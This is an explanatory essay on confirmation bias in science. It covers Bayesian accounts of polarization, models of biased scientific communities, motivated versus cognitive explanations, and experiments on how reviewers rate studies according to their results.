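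It would be stronger evidence of irrationality if people's confidence rose whatever they saw. Jern and colleagues imagine a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No prior can justify this, because under Bayes' rule a person's possible future beliefs must average out to their present belief, as they did with the Gloms and Fizos.

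In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues against Bayesian explanations of polarization. People can often predict which way their own opinions will shift, and he argues that standard Bayesian assumptions make such shifts irrational, whatever background beliefs people hold. Dorst changes those assumptions and proves that predictable polarization can be rational when, and only when, the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it isn't obvious.

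The objection applies to people's predictions about themselves, so it is weaker against the death-penalty model. An experimenter who has arranged for Alice to read one study on each side can predict that she will become more confident. Alice can't predict this unless she knows about the arrangement, because for all she knows both studies will agree. The objection would apply if she chose her reading each week knowing that it would leave her more convinced.

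## The case that biased scientists can form a reliable community

When scientists cling to a theory for bad reasons, some of their colleagues will be eager to prove them wrong, so a community may handle evidence better than its members do. The community may even benefit from stubborn scientists, because a theory that looks weak today will get a thorough test only if somebody keeps working on it. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* that philosophers of science, including Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn, have argued for decades that some dogmatism helps science in this way.

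### Refuting other people's theories

Nickerson thinks science owes its success less to scientists' criticism of their own ideas than to their eagerness to show that other people's are false. On this view, Popper's demand for falsification is easier to meet, since scientists don't have to attack theories they love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Popper himself used falsification in this practical sense as well as the logical one.

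Nickerson's best example is Millikan, who spent ten years on experiments meant to refute Einstein's particle theory of light. The results kept agreeing with Einstein's predictions, though Millikan still insisted that the theory was untenable. Nickerson suggests that the theory could hardly have had better support.

A favourable result can be stronger evidence for a theory when it comes from an opponent than when it comes from a supporter. Suppose that a supporter's laboratory would report a favourable result 90% of the time if the theory is true and 30% of the time if it is false, because the supporter tends to overlook mistakes that help the theory. An opponent's laboratory would report one 60% of the time if the theory is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A favourable result then multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 3 if it comes from the supporter and by 12 if it comes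 from the opponent. An unfavourable result divides those odds by 7 if it comes from the supporter and by about 2.4 if it comes from the opponent. Readers can learn a lot from both laboratories, provided they know which way each one leans and both publish whatever they find.

Stubbornness can also keep scientists working on a problem. Johannes Kepler believed, wrongly, that the planets' orbits fitted inside and around a nest of regular solids. The same faith in numerical harmony sustained him through 22 years of calculation, which produced his three correct laws of planetary motion. Nickerson doesn't offer this example as a defence of the bias, and it would be a poor one without a count of the people whose faith produced no discoveries.

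### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber give an evolutionary explanation of why people criticize others more readily than themselves. Humans depend on what others tell them, and so risk being misled. Listeners protect themselves by checking whether a claim fits with what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust enough can still persuade them by giving reasons they can check. Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate such arguments, rather than to improve a person's private beliefs.

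If reasoning evolved for arguing with others, people looking for arguments should show a strong confirmation bias, since a speaker gains little by making the other side's case. Mercier and Sperber predict that the bias will appear when people produce arguments but not when they evaluate them in order to learn something. They also predict that the same bias will make people good at falsifying other people's claims.

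There is good evidence that people test a hypothesis more critically when it isn't their own or when they want it to be false. In Wason's number task, fewer than one participant in ten falsified their own hypotheses, even when the experimenters told them to try. When a hypothesis comes from someone else, more people seem to try to falsify it, and they give it up more readily. In a 2002 study by Dawson and colleagues, participants did a version of Wason's card selection task in which the rule was a stereotype about a group. More than half of those who belonged to the group and found the stereotype unflattering chose the right cards, compared with under 20% in every other condition. Their motive to disprove the rule led them to the logically correct test.

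Group discussion has an even larger effect. About 10% of people solve the standard card task alone, but in one set of experiments 80% got it right when they worked in groups. Usually, once one member understands the problem, she can convince the rest, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". Some groups must also have worked out the answer during the discussion, because if each person has a 10% chance of solving the task alone, a group of five has only a 41% chance of including anyone who can, and it would take about 15 members to reach 80%. Mercier and Sperber report that this often happens, with members who are each partly right keeping the correct parts.

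They also argue against two simpler explanations. Transcripts show that most people changed their minds only after the arguments had thoroughly convinced them, which suggests they weren't just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. Greater effort in groups is also an unlikely explanation, because paying people to do well generally doesn't improve their reasoning.

The card task has an answer that one person can demonstrate to another in a few minutes. Scientific disputes seldom have such an answer, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that groups have very mixed results on other kinds of task. The death-penalty experiment also casts some doubt on their prediction about evaluation, because the students were partial when they evaluated studies. Mercier and Sperber reply that the students already had an opinion and were producing arguments for it. But a scientist who reads a rival's paper usually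 has an opinion too. If such reading counts as producing arguments, the theory gives little reason to expect scientists to change their minds when a rival is right, which they must do for the group to benefit.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people came to use it for reflection and decisions as well. The case for scientific communities needs only the finding that people look harder for faults in claims they reject, so it doesn't depend on who is right about evolution.

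### Continental drift

The philosopher Miriam Solomon has made the fullest historical case that bias helped a science. Her *Scientific Rationality and Human Reasoning* (1992) uses the example of continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1915. Wegener cited fossils in the southern continents, signs of past climates, and similarities between the rocks of South America and South Africa. But he could not name a force strong enough to move a continent, and it seemed physically impossible for rigid continents to push through the ocean floor.

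Solomon's *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* (2001) describes how geologists tended to take sides on continental drift rather than suspend judgment. Those who accepted drift had often worked in the Southern Hemisphere, or wanted sideways movements of the crust to explain how mountains form. Those who resisted it belonged to a tradition that explained the Earth by gradual change, and they often found the mathematical arguments of the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys impressive.

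Arthur Holmes, one supporter of continental drift, had done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere. He had also studied radioactivity, which led him to think that drift would let heat escape from inside the Earth. In his 1944 textbook, which became the standard English-language text outside the United States, he argued that convection currents moved the continents. The young British researchers who later did much to create plate tectonics learned geology from this book, and Solomon says this gave them an initial confirmation bias towards drift.

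New evidence arrived in the 1960s, including magnetic measurements of volcanic rocks and the sea floor. Specialists in ancient magnetism tended to accept drift first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, stratigraphers (who study layers of rock) and finally geologists who worked on the continents. Several people whose own results had at first seemed to count against drift continued to resist it. Nickerson, citing the 1992 paper, adds that geologists who had published little were the most likely to change their minds early. Solomon thought their old beliefs were less entrenched because they had defended those beliefs less.

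She concluded that bias and belief perseverance "made possible the distribution of effort" that advanced the debate. Holmes, for example, would not have written his textbook if he had followed the majority of geologists in the 1930s.

It is less clear that the useful disagreement came from bias. A larger share of Earth scientists accepted continental drift in Europe's colonies and former colonies than in Europe, while North American geologists largely dismissed it after a symposium in 1926. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* reports that the historian Henry Frankel attributes this split to differences in local geology. It also notes that geologists had no standard way of recording what they saw, so two could return from the same site with very different notes. A geologist who had examined the southern rocks therefore had more evidence for drift than a colleague who had only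 read about them and had some reason to distrust the descriptions. People with different evidence should have different priors. Differences in evidence may also explain the order in which specialists accepted drift in the 1960s, since a specialist in magnetism could judge the magnetic data better than a stratigrapher could.

Solomon could accept much of this. She prefers the neutral term "decision vectors" for the influences on scientists' choices, which include pride, training and peer pressure as well as confirmation bias, because she thinks what matters is how they divide a community's effort. But in that case the episode supports the value of disagreement in general, and bias is only one possible source of disagreement.

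Nickerson notes that Solomon doesn't claim bias was the only way to divide the effort productively, and he thinks progress could have been faster if geologists had divided it another way. Stubbornness may also have had little effect on when the debate was settled. The historian Naomi Oreskes, quoted in Pellegrini (2019), attributes the settlement to Cold War funding, which hugely expanded geophysical research. *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, a reply to Solomon's later book, objects that arguably no theory, including plate tectonics, has ever met her standard for a proper consensus.

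### A model of stubborn inquirers

Zollman (2025) points out that researchers can't ask people to stop being influenced by confirmation bias and then observe how their group changes, but they can do this in a model.

In Gabriel and O'Connor's model, a group of simulated agents faces a slot machine with two arms. Arm B pays out 50% of the time and arm A 49.9%. The agents aren't given these rates and try to find the better arm, much as scientists might try to find the better of two theories or treatments. Each agent keeps a count of successes (α) and failures (β) for each arm, starting with random numbers between 0 and 4, and estimates the arm's payout rate as α/(α + β). In every round, each agent pulls the arm with the higher estimate 1,000 times and shares the results with everyone.

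Unbiased agents add all the results to their counts. Groups of such agents always end up agreeing, but sometimes on the wrong arm. If one agent pulls A, the worse arm, 1,000 times and another pulls B 1,000 times, A will have more successes about 47% of the time. An agent who starts with two successes and two failures for B, and then sees 480 successes in 1,000 pulls, will lower her estimate from 50% to 48% and may switch to A. If the others see the same result and switch too, nobody will be pulling B, and the group won't find out that the result was bad luck.

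Gabriel and O'Connor add bias by letting agents ignore one another's results, though never their own. The agent works out λ, the probability of getting exactly that number of successes given her current beliefs, and accepts the result with probability:

P(accept) = λ^t

The number t sets the strength of the bias. If t is 0, an agent accepts everything. The table gives the chance of acceptance for an agent who has seen arm B succeed 5,000 times and fail 5,000 times.

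| Successes in 1,000 pulls of B | λ | Accepts if t = 0.25 | Accepts if t = 0.5 | Accepts if t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4% | 39% | 16% | 6% |
| 480 | 1.2% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 450 | 0.03% | 13% | 2% | 0.2% |

They ran 1,000 simulated groups at each setting. Groups settled on the better arm more often as the bias grew stronger, up to 0.75, the highest value they tried. An unlucky run still discourages the agent who had it, but her colleagues are less likely to give up on B too, so somebody usually keeps testing it until the evidence for it is convincing.

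Biased groups take longer to agree. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, but at t = 0.75, a few per cent of groups still hadn't agreed after 30,000. Gabriel and O'Connor note that a group that needs a decent answer soon may do better with less stubborn members.

Bias does harm when agents always reject results they consider unlikely instead of occasionally accepting them. An agent who wrongly prefers A may then ignore every result that could correct her, and the group can split permanently into two camps. So bias helps only if each agent stays at least slightly open to everyone else's evidence.

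The table also gives reason to doubt how well the model represents confirmation bias. At t = 0.25, the agent ignores 61% of results that match her expectations perfectly, because any exact number of successes is improbable. She is also as likely to ignore 520 successes as 480, although 520 would make her preferred arm look better. Much of the slowdown in learning therefore comes from a general tendency to ignore other agents' data, which is somewhat stronger when the results are surprising. Gabriel and O'Connor's original 2024 paper partly addresses this problem with another version of the model, in which agents consider only which arm the data favour and tend to reject data against the arm they prefer. More bias improved those groups' choices too.

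Hearing less of each other's evidence can by itself help scientists in models of this kind. Zollman had found earlier that groups can reach the truth more often when their members share results with fewer colleagues. But *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015) found that this happens only in a small range of cases where learning is especially hard. Gabriel and O'Connor deliberately chose a hard case, arguing that real scientific problems are hard. In their model, it would take about two million pulls of each arm before the difference between the arms clearly stood out from chance. On easier problems, most unbiased groups find the better arm anyway, so bias has little room to help.

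The result also relies on agents who always pull the arm they think is better. *The mix matters* presents a related model of scientists who disagree, in which moving towards peers' opinions harms inquiry only if the scientists pursue just the hypotheses they think most likely to be true. But scientists can work on a theory they doubt. A laboratory can keep an unpopular hypothesis under study by assigning one student to it, without anyone misreading the evidence.

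More recent work strengthens the case for variety rather than for bias. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulates agents that develop their own theories and, to varying degrees, copy those that seem to be succeeding. Strong copying made the theories' predictions much more alike. The communities became good at discarding their worst theories, but their best ones got worse because no agent explored far enough to find something better. Gabriel and O'Connor cite several other models in which distrust, limited communication or different search strategies help a group by keeping its members' beliefs diverse, but can permanently divide it if taken too far.

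### When a whole field shares one belief

Gabriel and O'Connor's agents form their first opinions independently, so in a group of six, the chance that all of them start out preferring the worse arm is only about 1 in 64. Scientists who had the same teachers and read the same textbooks are not independent. If they all begin with the same mistaken belief, their stubbornness makes it harder to correct, and there is no opposing group to challenge it. Argument doesn't help much either. Mercier and Sperber report that when people who already agree discuss a question, they give each other new reasons that nobody refutes, and the group's opinion hardens.

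Solomon thinks that biases failed to balance in genetics. From about 1920, most geneticists in the United States and Britain held that chromosomes controlled the cell. They could not explain how cells with identical chromosomes become as different as skin and nerve, and they mostly ignored the problem. Embryologists and many European biologists took it seriously, and French research on the rest of the cell later helped to explain how genes switch on and off. But the American and British geneticists had far more support from institutions and industry. They took many years to absorb Barbara McClintock's work on how genes affect one another, and Solomon says that they completely lost some of Tracy Sonneborn's findings on inheritance outside the chromosomes. She concludes that there is "no invisible hand of reason" to make biases balance.

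McClintock's experience also shows that a dissenter is not enough if few people listen. In the model, every result reaches every agent, and agents don't consider who sent it. Real results have to get past referees and funders, who may hold unfamiliar work to different standards.

Dissenters also have an obligation to report evidence honestly and be open to persuasion by it. The agents in the model agree about what counts as a success and report every pull honestly, so their disputes eventually end. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* criticizes Solomon for praising dissent without considering how people have used it as a political weapon, for example against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer. A critic whom no result could persuade keeps a rival hypothesis alive but doesn't help anyone test it.

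Some of these conditions can be created deliberately. In adversarial collaboration, for instance, opponents agree beforehand on what each result would show. Solomon recommends grants and prizes for neglected approaches. These incentives could support a rival theory even if every scientist in the field weighed the evidence fairly.

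## Do motives or limits of thought produce the bias?

Funding a neglected theory helps regardless of what makes scientists biased, but changing how an individual scientist reasons requires knowing the cause. If wishes produce the bias, a scientist who doesn't care which theory wins should be free of it, but if limits of attention and memory produce it, not caring won't prevent it.

Cognitive accounts hold that people think about one hypothesis at a time and find it hard to consider what would count against it. Motivational accounts hold that people reason towards the conclusions they want. On James Friedrich's pragmatic account, people test hypotheses so as to avoid the mistakes that would cost them most, and finding the truth is incidental. The accounts make different predictions:

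| Explanation | Who should show the bias | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of thought | Anyone considering a single hypothesis | Drawing attention to a rival |
| Wishes | People who want a particular answer | Changing which answer they want |
| Costly errors | People for whom one mistake is worse than the other | Changing what the mistakes cost |

### Confirming without caring

Jonathan Evans argued in 1989 that people confirm their hypotheses because they can't think how to falsify them, not because they want to confirm them. He thought people attend to positive information, such as the things a rule mentions. In Wason's card task, people see why the 7 matters only if they think about what should not be on its back.

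Derek Koehler (not the Jonathan Koehler who studied scientists' judgments) reached a compatible conclusion in his 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. People who explain or imagine how something might happen tend to think it more likely afterwards. Before the 1976 US presidential election, for example, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, and each group became more inclined to predict the result it had imagined. Carroll chose which result each person imagined, so their political preferences can't explain the difference. Koehler suggested that people who suppose a hypothesis is true for the sake of argument begin to interpret the evidence as if it were true, and don't fully stop doing so afterwards. Scientists make such suppositions whenever they work out what a theory predicts.

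Evans's "can't" is probably too strong. Nickerson describes a study by Perkins, Farady and Bushey in which people gave reasons mainly for their own side of a controversial issue, but could give reasons for the other side when the experimenters asked. In 1993 Perkins, Tishman and Jay attributed the failure to motivation. That doesn't follow if motivation means wanting a particular answer, because people may not have bothered to think further. Jonathan Baron found that many people rate one-sided arguments as better than two-sided ones, so they might also leave out opposing reasons because they think that makes an argument better.

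### How a wish could change a belief

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. She proposes that the second motive works through ordinary thinking. People who want to believe something search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they succeed, they accept the conclusion, without noticing that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different one. If they fail, they have to accept the conclusion they didn't want.

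Kunda and her colleagues tested both parts of this theory by leading introverts and extraverts to believe that one of the two traits was beneficial. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait, but the extraverts always rated themselves well above the introverts. In related experiments, people who had learned that introversion was desirable recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. The speed suggests that the wish to see themselves as introverted affected how they searched their memories, since someone who only wanted to make a good impression would have had no obvious reason to remember faster.

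Critics in the 1970s objected that prior beliefs could explain every supposed effect of motivation. For example, a student who usually does well has some reason to blame a failed exam on bad luck. Kunda's answer relies partly on experiments in which people freely argued for something they opposed and then came to oppose it less. Their opinions did not change when they could blame their discomfort on something else. If they were only inferring their opinions from their behaviour, their explanation of the discomfort should have made no difference.

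An experiment Kunda published in 1987 comes closer to the evaluation of scientific evidence. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little, while heavy and light drinkers among the men did not differ in this way. If the women's doubts came only from a general belief among coffee drinkers that caffeine is safe, the men should have shown the same difference. The men are an imperfect control, though, because a healthy woman who has drunk coffee for years has a little evidence of her own that it is harmless to women.

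Wanting to be accurate sometimes reduces bias. People who were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. Telling them afterwards made no difference, so the benefit seems to come from taking in the evidence more carefully. Wanting to be accurate also doesn't help when people don't know a better method. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were thinking harder about all the information they had.

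### Checking bad news

In the enzyme test that MacCoun describes, from Ditto and Lopez's 1992 paper, students put a strip of ordinary yellow paper in their saliva. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they had a deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. Everyone saw the same thing, so the extra checking after bad news came from what the students took the strip to mean.

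Another experiment in the paper concerned someone else's abilities. According to Decision Science News, participants turned over cards with information about a student. If they liked him, they kept looking for a reason to say something nice, but if they disliked him, they stopped after a few cards.

Neither experiment completely separates what people want from what they expect. Most students expect to be healthy, and people may expect a likeable person to be clever. Edwards and Smith (1996) propose that conflict with a prior belief is enough to trigger closer scrutiny. If so, a scientist could examine a contrary result more critically without caring whether it was true.

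The enzyme test counts against the simplest form of Friedrich's account. If a condition is dangerous, the worse mistake is usually to think you don't have it when you do, so a student trying to avoid that mistake should have rechecked a good result. Friedrich could count distress as a harm to be avoided, but then his prediction would be hard to tell apart from Kunda's. His account does better where the consequences are practical, as in the version of Wason's number task in which people tested more diligently when the valuable triples were those that broke the rule.

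Wishes may also affect some stages of reasoning more than others. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which people's preferences distorted how they evaluated information but not which information they chose to see. In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues combined many studies of how people choose between congenial and uncongenial information, and found a moderate preference for the congenial. The preference reversed when the uncongenial information would help people reach a goal.

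### Wanting a rule to be false

The Cornell psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this idea in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. They used the Wason card task because solving it requires choosing the cards that could prove a rule wrong.

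In their first experiment, 44 Cornell undergraduates answered 24 questions about their emotions and learned that they were high or low in "emotional lability". Some students then tested the hypothesis that everyone low in lability in a group of monks and rabbis had died early, while others tested the same hypothesis about those high in lability. Each student saw four cards, which showed low lability, high lability, early death and late death, and had to turn over two. To test the claim about low lability, a student should turn over "low lability" and "late death".

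Of the 24 students whose own type was supposed to die early, 11 chose correctly (46%), compared with two of the other 20 (10%). Most students in both groups turned over the card for the type that the hypothesis mentioned (22 of the 24 and 15 of the 20). The difference came mainly from the "late death" card, which people usually overlook.

In the second experiment, which used stereotypes, Dawson and colleagues gave the 80 participants the harder instruction to choose as many cards as they needed. Of the 31 people testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% succeeded, compared with 16% of the other 49. Familiarity with the group doesn't explain the difference, because people testing a flattering stereotype about their own group did no better than outsiders.

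The results with stereotypes don't show whether people did well because they disliked the rule or because they disbelieved it. A woman who drives well is a counterexample to "All women are bad drivers", and earlier experiments had found that people do better when they suspect that a rule is false. The experiment with monks and rabbis is less open to this objection, because the students had learned their type only minutes before and had little reason besides their own interest to doubt one version of the hypothesis more than the other.

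These results count against the claim that people can't think how to falsify a rule, since many can when they want to. But about half of the threatened students still failed. A general wish to succeed isn't enough, since paying people rarely improves their performance. The limits Evans described are real, but wanting to reject the particular rule helps some people overcome them. Dawson and colleagues doubt that the success would carry over to an abstract version of the task, because people were probably thinking "this can't be right" and had not learned to look for exceptions in general.

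### Learning more from confirming outcomes

Recent experiments measure the bias in simpler decisions, in which people repeatedly choose between two options and learn how well each one pays. The usual model is:

New estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. If someone expects 0.5 from an option, receives 1 and has a learning rate of 0.2, her new estimate is 0.6. An unbiased learner in this model uses the same rate whether the outcome is better or worse than she expected.

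Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, ran two experiments with 20 people each. Participants who saw only the outcome of the option they had chosen learned more when it was better than they expected than when it was worse. To test whether this was a general preference for good news, the researchers also showed participants in the other experiment what the rejected option would have paid. These participants learned more about the rejected option when it did worse than they expected. The best-fitting model had a higher learning rate for outcomes that supported the person's choice than for outcomes that did not.

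Suppose these rates are 0.3 and 0.1, and that two options each pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If someone keeps choosing the same option, her estimate for it will settle around 0.75, and her estimate for the other around 0.25. The option she chose will therefore seem better to her, although the two are identical. This exaggeration can be useful when one option is better. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes research suggesting that a larger perceived difference helps people whose choices are partly random to pick the better option more often.

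The statistics behind these findings are in dispute. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, points out that an unbiased learner should react less to each new outcome as evidence accumulates. After n outcomes, a Bayesian who started with no idea how often an option pays will use a learning rate of 1/(n + 3) for good and bad news alike, so the rate falls from 1/3 for the first outcome to 1/12 for the tenth. Godara simulated such learners and analysed their choices with the standard model, which assumes constant rates, and the analysis wrongly indicated a confirmation bias. Both a bias and a falling rate make people switch options less often, so a model with constant rates can fit the infrequent switching only by adding a bias.

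Cecchi and Palminteri (2025), in *Genuine Learning Biases Persist After Accounting for Temporally Decreasing Learning Rates*, reanalysed six datasets and found that the bias remained when they allowed learning rates to fall over time. Godara (2026), in *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, objects that they considered only one pattern of decline and applied a model for stable payouts to tasks in which the payouts reversed halfway. Godara also found almost no agreement between the learning rates fitted to the same person in different kinds of task, with values from −0.01 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These rates are therefore a poor measure of how biased any one person is, whoever is right about the average. In the gambling study *Learning From Success or Failure?*, the bias vanished once the rates could vary over time, but each model fitted about half of the 109 participants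 better, so the data did not clearly favour either.

Habit can also look like bias, because someone who tends to repeat her last choice will seem to ignore its bad results. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) found that allowing for habit shrank the bias but did not remove it. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, show that this correction is too weak. They simulated people with habits but no bias, based on the participants in ten published experiments, and the corrected analysis still detected a bias in nearly every case. With a better fitting method, the false bias in one task disappeared only after about 7,000 choices, while these experiments usually have 200 to 400.

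They therefore tested whether the bias in the real data was larger than habit alone would produce. The number of experiments with a significant difference between the two learning rates fell from six to five. When they measured the difference relative to the overall speed of learning, the number fell from eight to four. Across all ten experiments combined, the bias remained clear on both measures. The evidence for unequal learning is good overall, though weaker than the original papers suggested.

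Wishes may contribute to the bias in these tasks, since people presumably like to find that they chose well. In 2020, Valérian Chambon and colleagues found that the asymmetry appeared when people chose freely but not when the computer chose for them. Experiments on pain can help separate expectations from wishes, because few people hope for more pain. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* describes a study in which participants saw cues that gave no information about how painful a stimulus would be. They learned more from experiences that matched the cue, and the same was true when they judged other people's pain or their own mental effort. Expectation seems to be enough to produce unequal learning, even when the confirming news is bad.

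A false belief can also survive without any bias in learning. *The road not taken* describes experiments in which people chose between two identical options after training that made them seem different. When both options paid off 25% of the time, people tried each about equally and discovered that they were the same, but when both paid off 75% of the time, people tended to settle on one early and never found out. A laboratory with a productive method could likewise keep a false belief about the alternatives it has stopped trying.

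### Confidence and contrary evidence

Brain-imaging studies have found that people process new evidence differently once they are confident in a decision. Rollwage and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, say how confident they were, and then look at more dots before deciding again. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. After a confident decision, the brain signals followed new evidence more closely if it agreed with the decision, and hardly followed it if it disagreed.

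Confident people should need more contrary evidence to change their minds, because they start from higher odds. But Bayes' rule gives them no reason to give that evidence less weight. They also have no obvious reason to want the dots to move left. Two of the researchers, Rollwage and Stephen Fleming, later showed in simulations that ignoring contrary evidence when confident can improve decisions, provided confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

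In 2020, Kappes and colleagues found a similar pattern in people judging house prices. Participants bet on their own judgments and then saw how much a partner had bet. The size of the partner's bet influenced them mainly when the partner agreed with them, and activity in a region at the front of the brain also tracked the bet mainly in those cases. Such recordings help to show when contrary evidence loses its influence, but not whether the person wanted to ignore it.

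Confidence may have the opposite effect on what people choose to read. Hart and colleagues found that people who were confident in their views had a weaker preference for information that agreed with them. So a confident scientist might be willing to read a rival's paper and still learn little from it, but nobody has combined the two kinds of study to show this.

### A scientist with nothing at stake

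Several of these mechanisms need only a hypothesis or an expectation, which a scientist has as soon as she designs an experiment. She can neglect a rival theory, become more confident in her own by working out its consequences, and learn less from results that don't fit it. She can also stop testing an alternative too early because her current approach works well enough.

People must prefer a conclusion before they search memory in the way Kunda describes or recheck a result because it is unwelcome. Such a preference is easy to create. Dawson's students acquired one from a questionnaire, and a scientist may acquire one by predicting a result in front of her colleagues. Friedrich's account requires something at stake but no favourite theory. A toxicologist with no opinion about a chemical may still search harder for signs of harm because missing a poison would be worse than raising a false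 alarm.

Removing a scientist's personal stake in the result would therefore remove only part of the bias, and it could make some tests worse. The students with no personal reason to reject the rule usually overlooked the card that could have refuted it. An indifferent scientist may judge an answer more fairly than a committed opponent would, but she is less likely to think of the question that would expose a mistake.

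## Do scientists rate studies by their results?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public. Scientists might do better because they know how to judge methods, or worse because they have spent years defending one theory. To find out, researchers have sent scientists invented papers that differ only in their results, and have looked for signs of bias in real reviews and data analyses.

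### Reviewers for a behaviourist journal

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) describes what was apparently the first controlled experiment on how referees judge papers. Mahoney chose 75 people who had reviewed for the Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis, which promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for their schoolwork. Other psychologists had recently argued that such rewards can backfire, because a child who gets prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest in puzzles when the prizes stop. Most behaviourists rejected this argument.

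Mahoney asked the reviewers to assess a short paper about an experiment that never took place. For some weeks, one group of preschool children won toys for doing better at puzzles, a second group had the same puzzles but no prizes, and a third had no puzzles. The important data came from a follow-up after the prizes had stopped.

Each reviewer received one of five versions, chosen at random, all with the same introduction and methods. In one, the results supported the behaviourists. In another, Mahoney swapped the data for the first two groups, so the results counted against the behaviourists. A third had no results. The last two had ambiguous results, which one discussion section interpreted in the behaviourists' favour and the other against them.

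Sixty-seven reviewers replied. They graded each part of the paper on a four-step scale, which Mahoney scored as 0, 2, 4 or 6. The last column of the table concerns a mistake that Mahoney had left in the paper by accident.

| Version | Relevance | Methods | Contribution | Recommendation | Mentioned the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable results | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Disagreeable results | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
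| No results | 5.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, agreeable discussion | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, disagreeable discussion | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers rated the same methods 4.2 when they led to agreeable results and 2.4 when they led to disagreeable ones. They typically recommended accepting the agreeable version after moderate revisions, and rejecting the disagreeable version or requiring major changes. One reviewer called the agreeable version "a very fine study", while another said the disagreeable one had so many problems that it was hard to know where to begin. Both versions reported equally clear differences between the groups of children, so the reviewers weren't simply favoring papers that found a difference.

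The difference in the methods ratings is large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but it comes from only about a dozen reviewers in each group. With groups this small, a difference of much less than 1.7 points would not have been statistically significant. If the true difference was one point, Mahoney could have detected it only in a sample where the difference happened to be larger. His confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 3.78 points.

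The accidental mistake is weaker evidence than it seems from the percentages. The methods section described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and a table gave data for 12 children. Three of the 12 reviewers who saw agreeable results mentioned the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw disagreeable ones. If one fewer reviewer in the second group had mentioned it, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Only 11 of the 27 reviewers who saw the two mixed versions mentioned it. Reviewers liked those versions least, so they should have found the mistake most often there if dislike makes people read more closely. Mahoney also knew only what the reviewers wrote, and someone who liked the paper may have spotted the mistake and thought it too trivial to mention.

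Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs about rewards from the journal they reviewed for, rather than asking them. This probably made the bias look smaller than it was, since any reviewer who disagreed with the behaviourists would have brought the two averages closer together.

The ratings of the mixed versions suggest that partisanship was not the only influence on the reviewers. They seem to have objected to unclear data at least as much as to data that contradicted their views. Taking the behaviourists' side in the discussion did not help the paper, which scored 0.5 with that discussion and 1.4 with the opposite one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

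### Parapsychologists and sceptics

In a 1993 experiment by Jonathan Koehler, 297 graduate students in the sciences gave better ratings to research reports whose conclusions they agreed with. This agreement effect was larger among students with strong beliefs. Koehler's paper also gave a Bayesian defence of the effect.

Kaplan (2009) writes in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* that the difference did not come from harsh criticism of the reports that students disagreed with. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly if they agree with its findings, and become sceptical if they don't. Mahoney's results suggest that reviewers are both lenient when they agree with the results and harsh when they don't. His reviewers rated the methods at 3.4 when they saw no results, 4.2 with agreeable results and 2.4 with disagreeable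 ones, though his groups were too small to measure either difference from the no-results rating well.

Koehler then surveyed working scientists on both sides of a real dispute. He used the ganzfeld experiment, a test of telepathy in which one person concentrates on a picture or film clip and another, in a separate place, tries to identify it. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) reports that 38% of the 195 parapsychologists he wrote to replied, or about 74, as did 30% of the 131 sceptics, or about 39. Each rated an invented but realistic report on seven-point scales. The reports described either careful or careless methods for choosing the targets at random, keeping the two people apart and preventing the judges from knowing the answer. The results either supported telepathy or did not.

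Both camps gave higher ratings to studies whose results supported their view. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but this difference was only marginally significant. Even a real difference would not show that the sceptics were less reasonable, since they may have been surer of their view.

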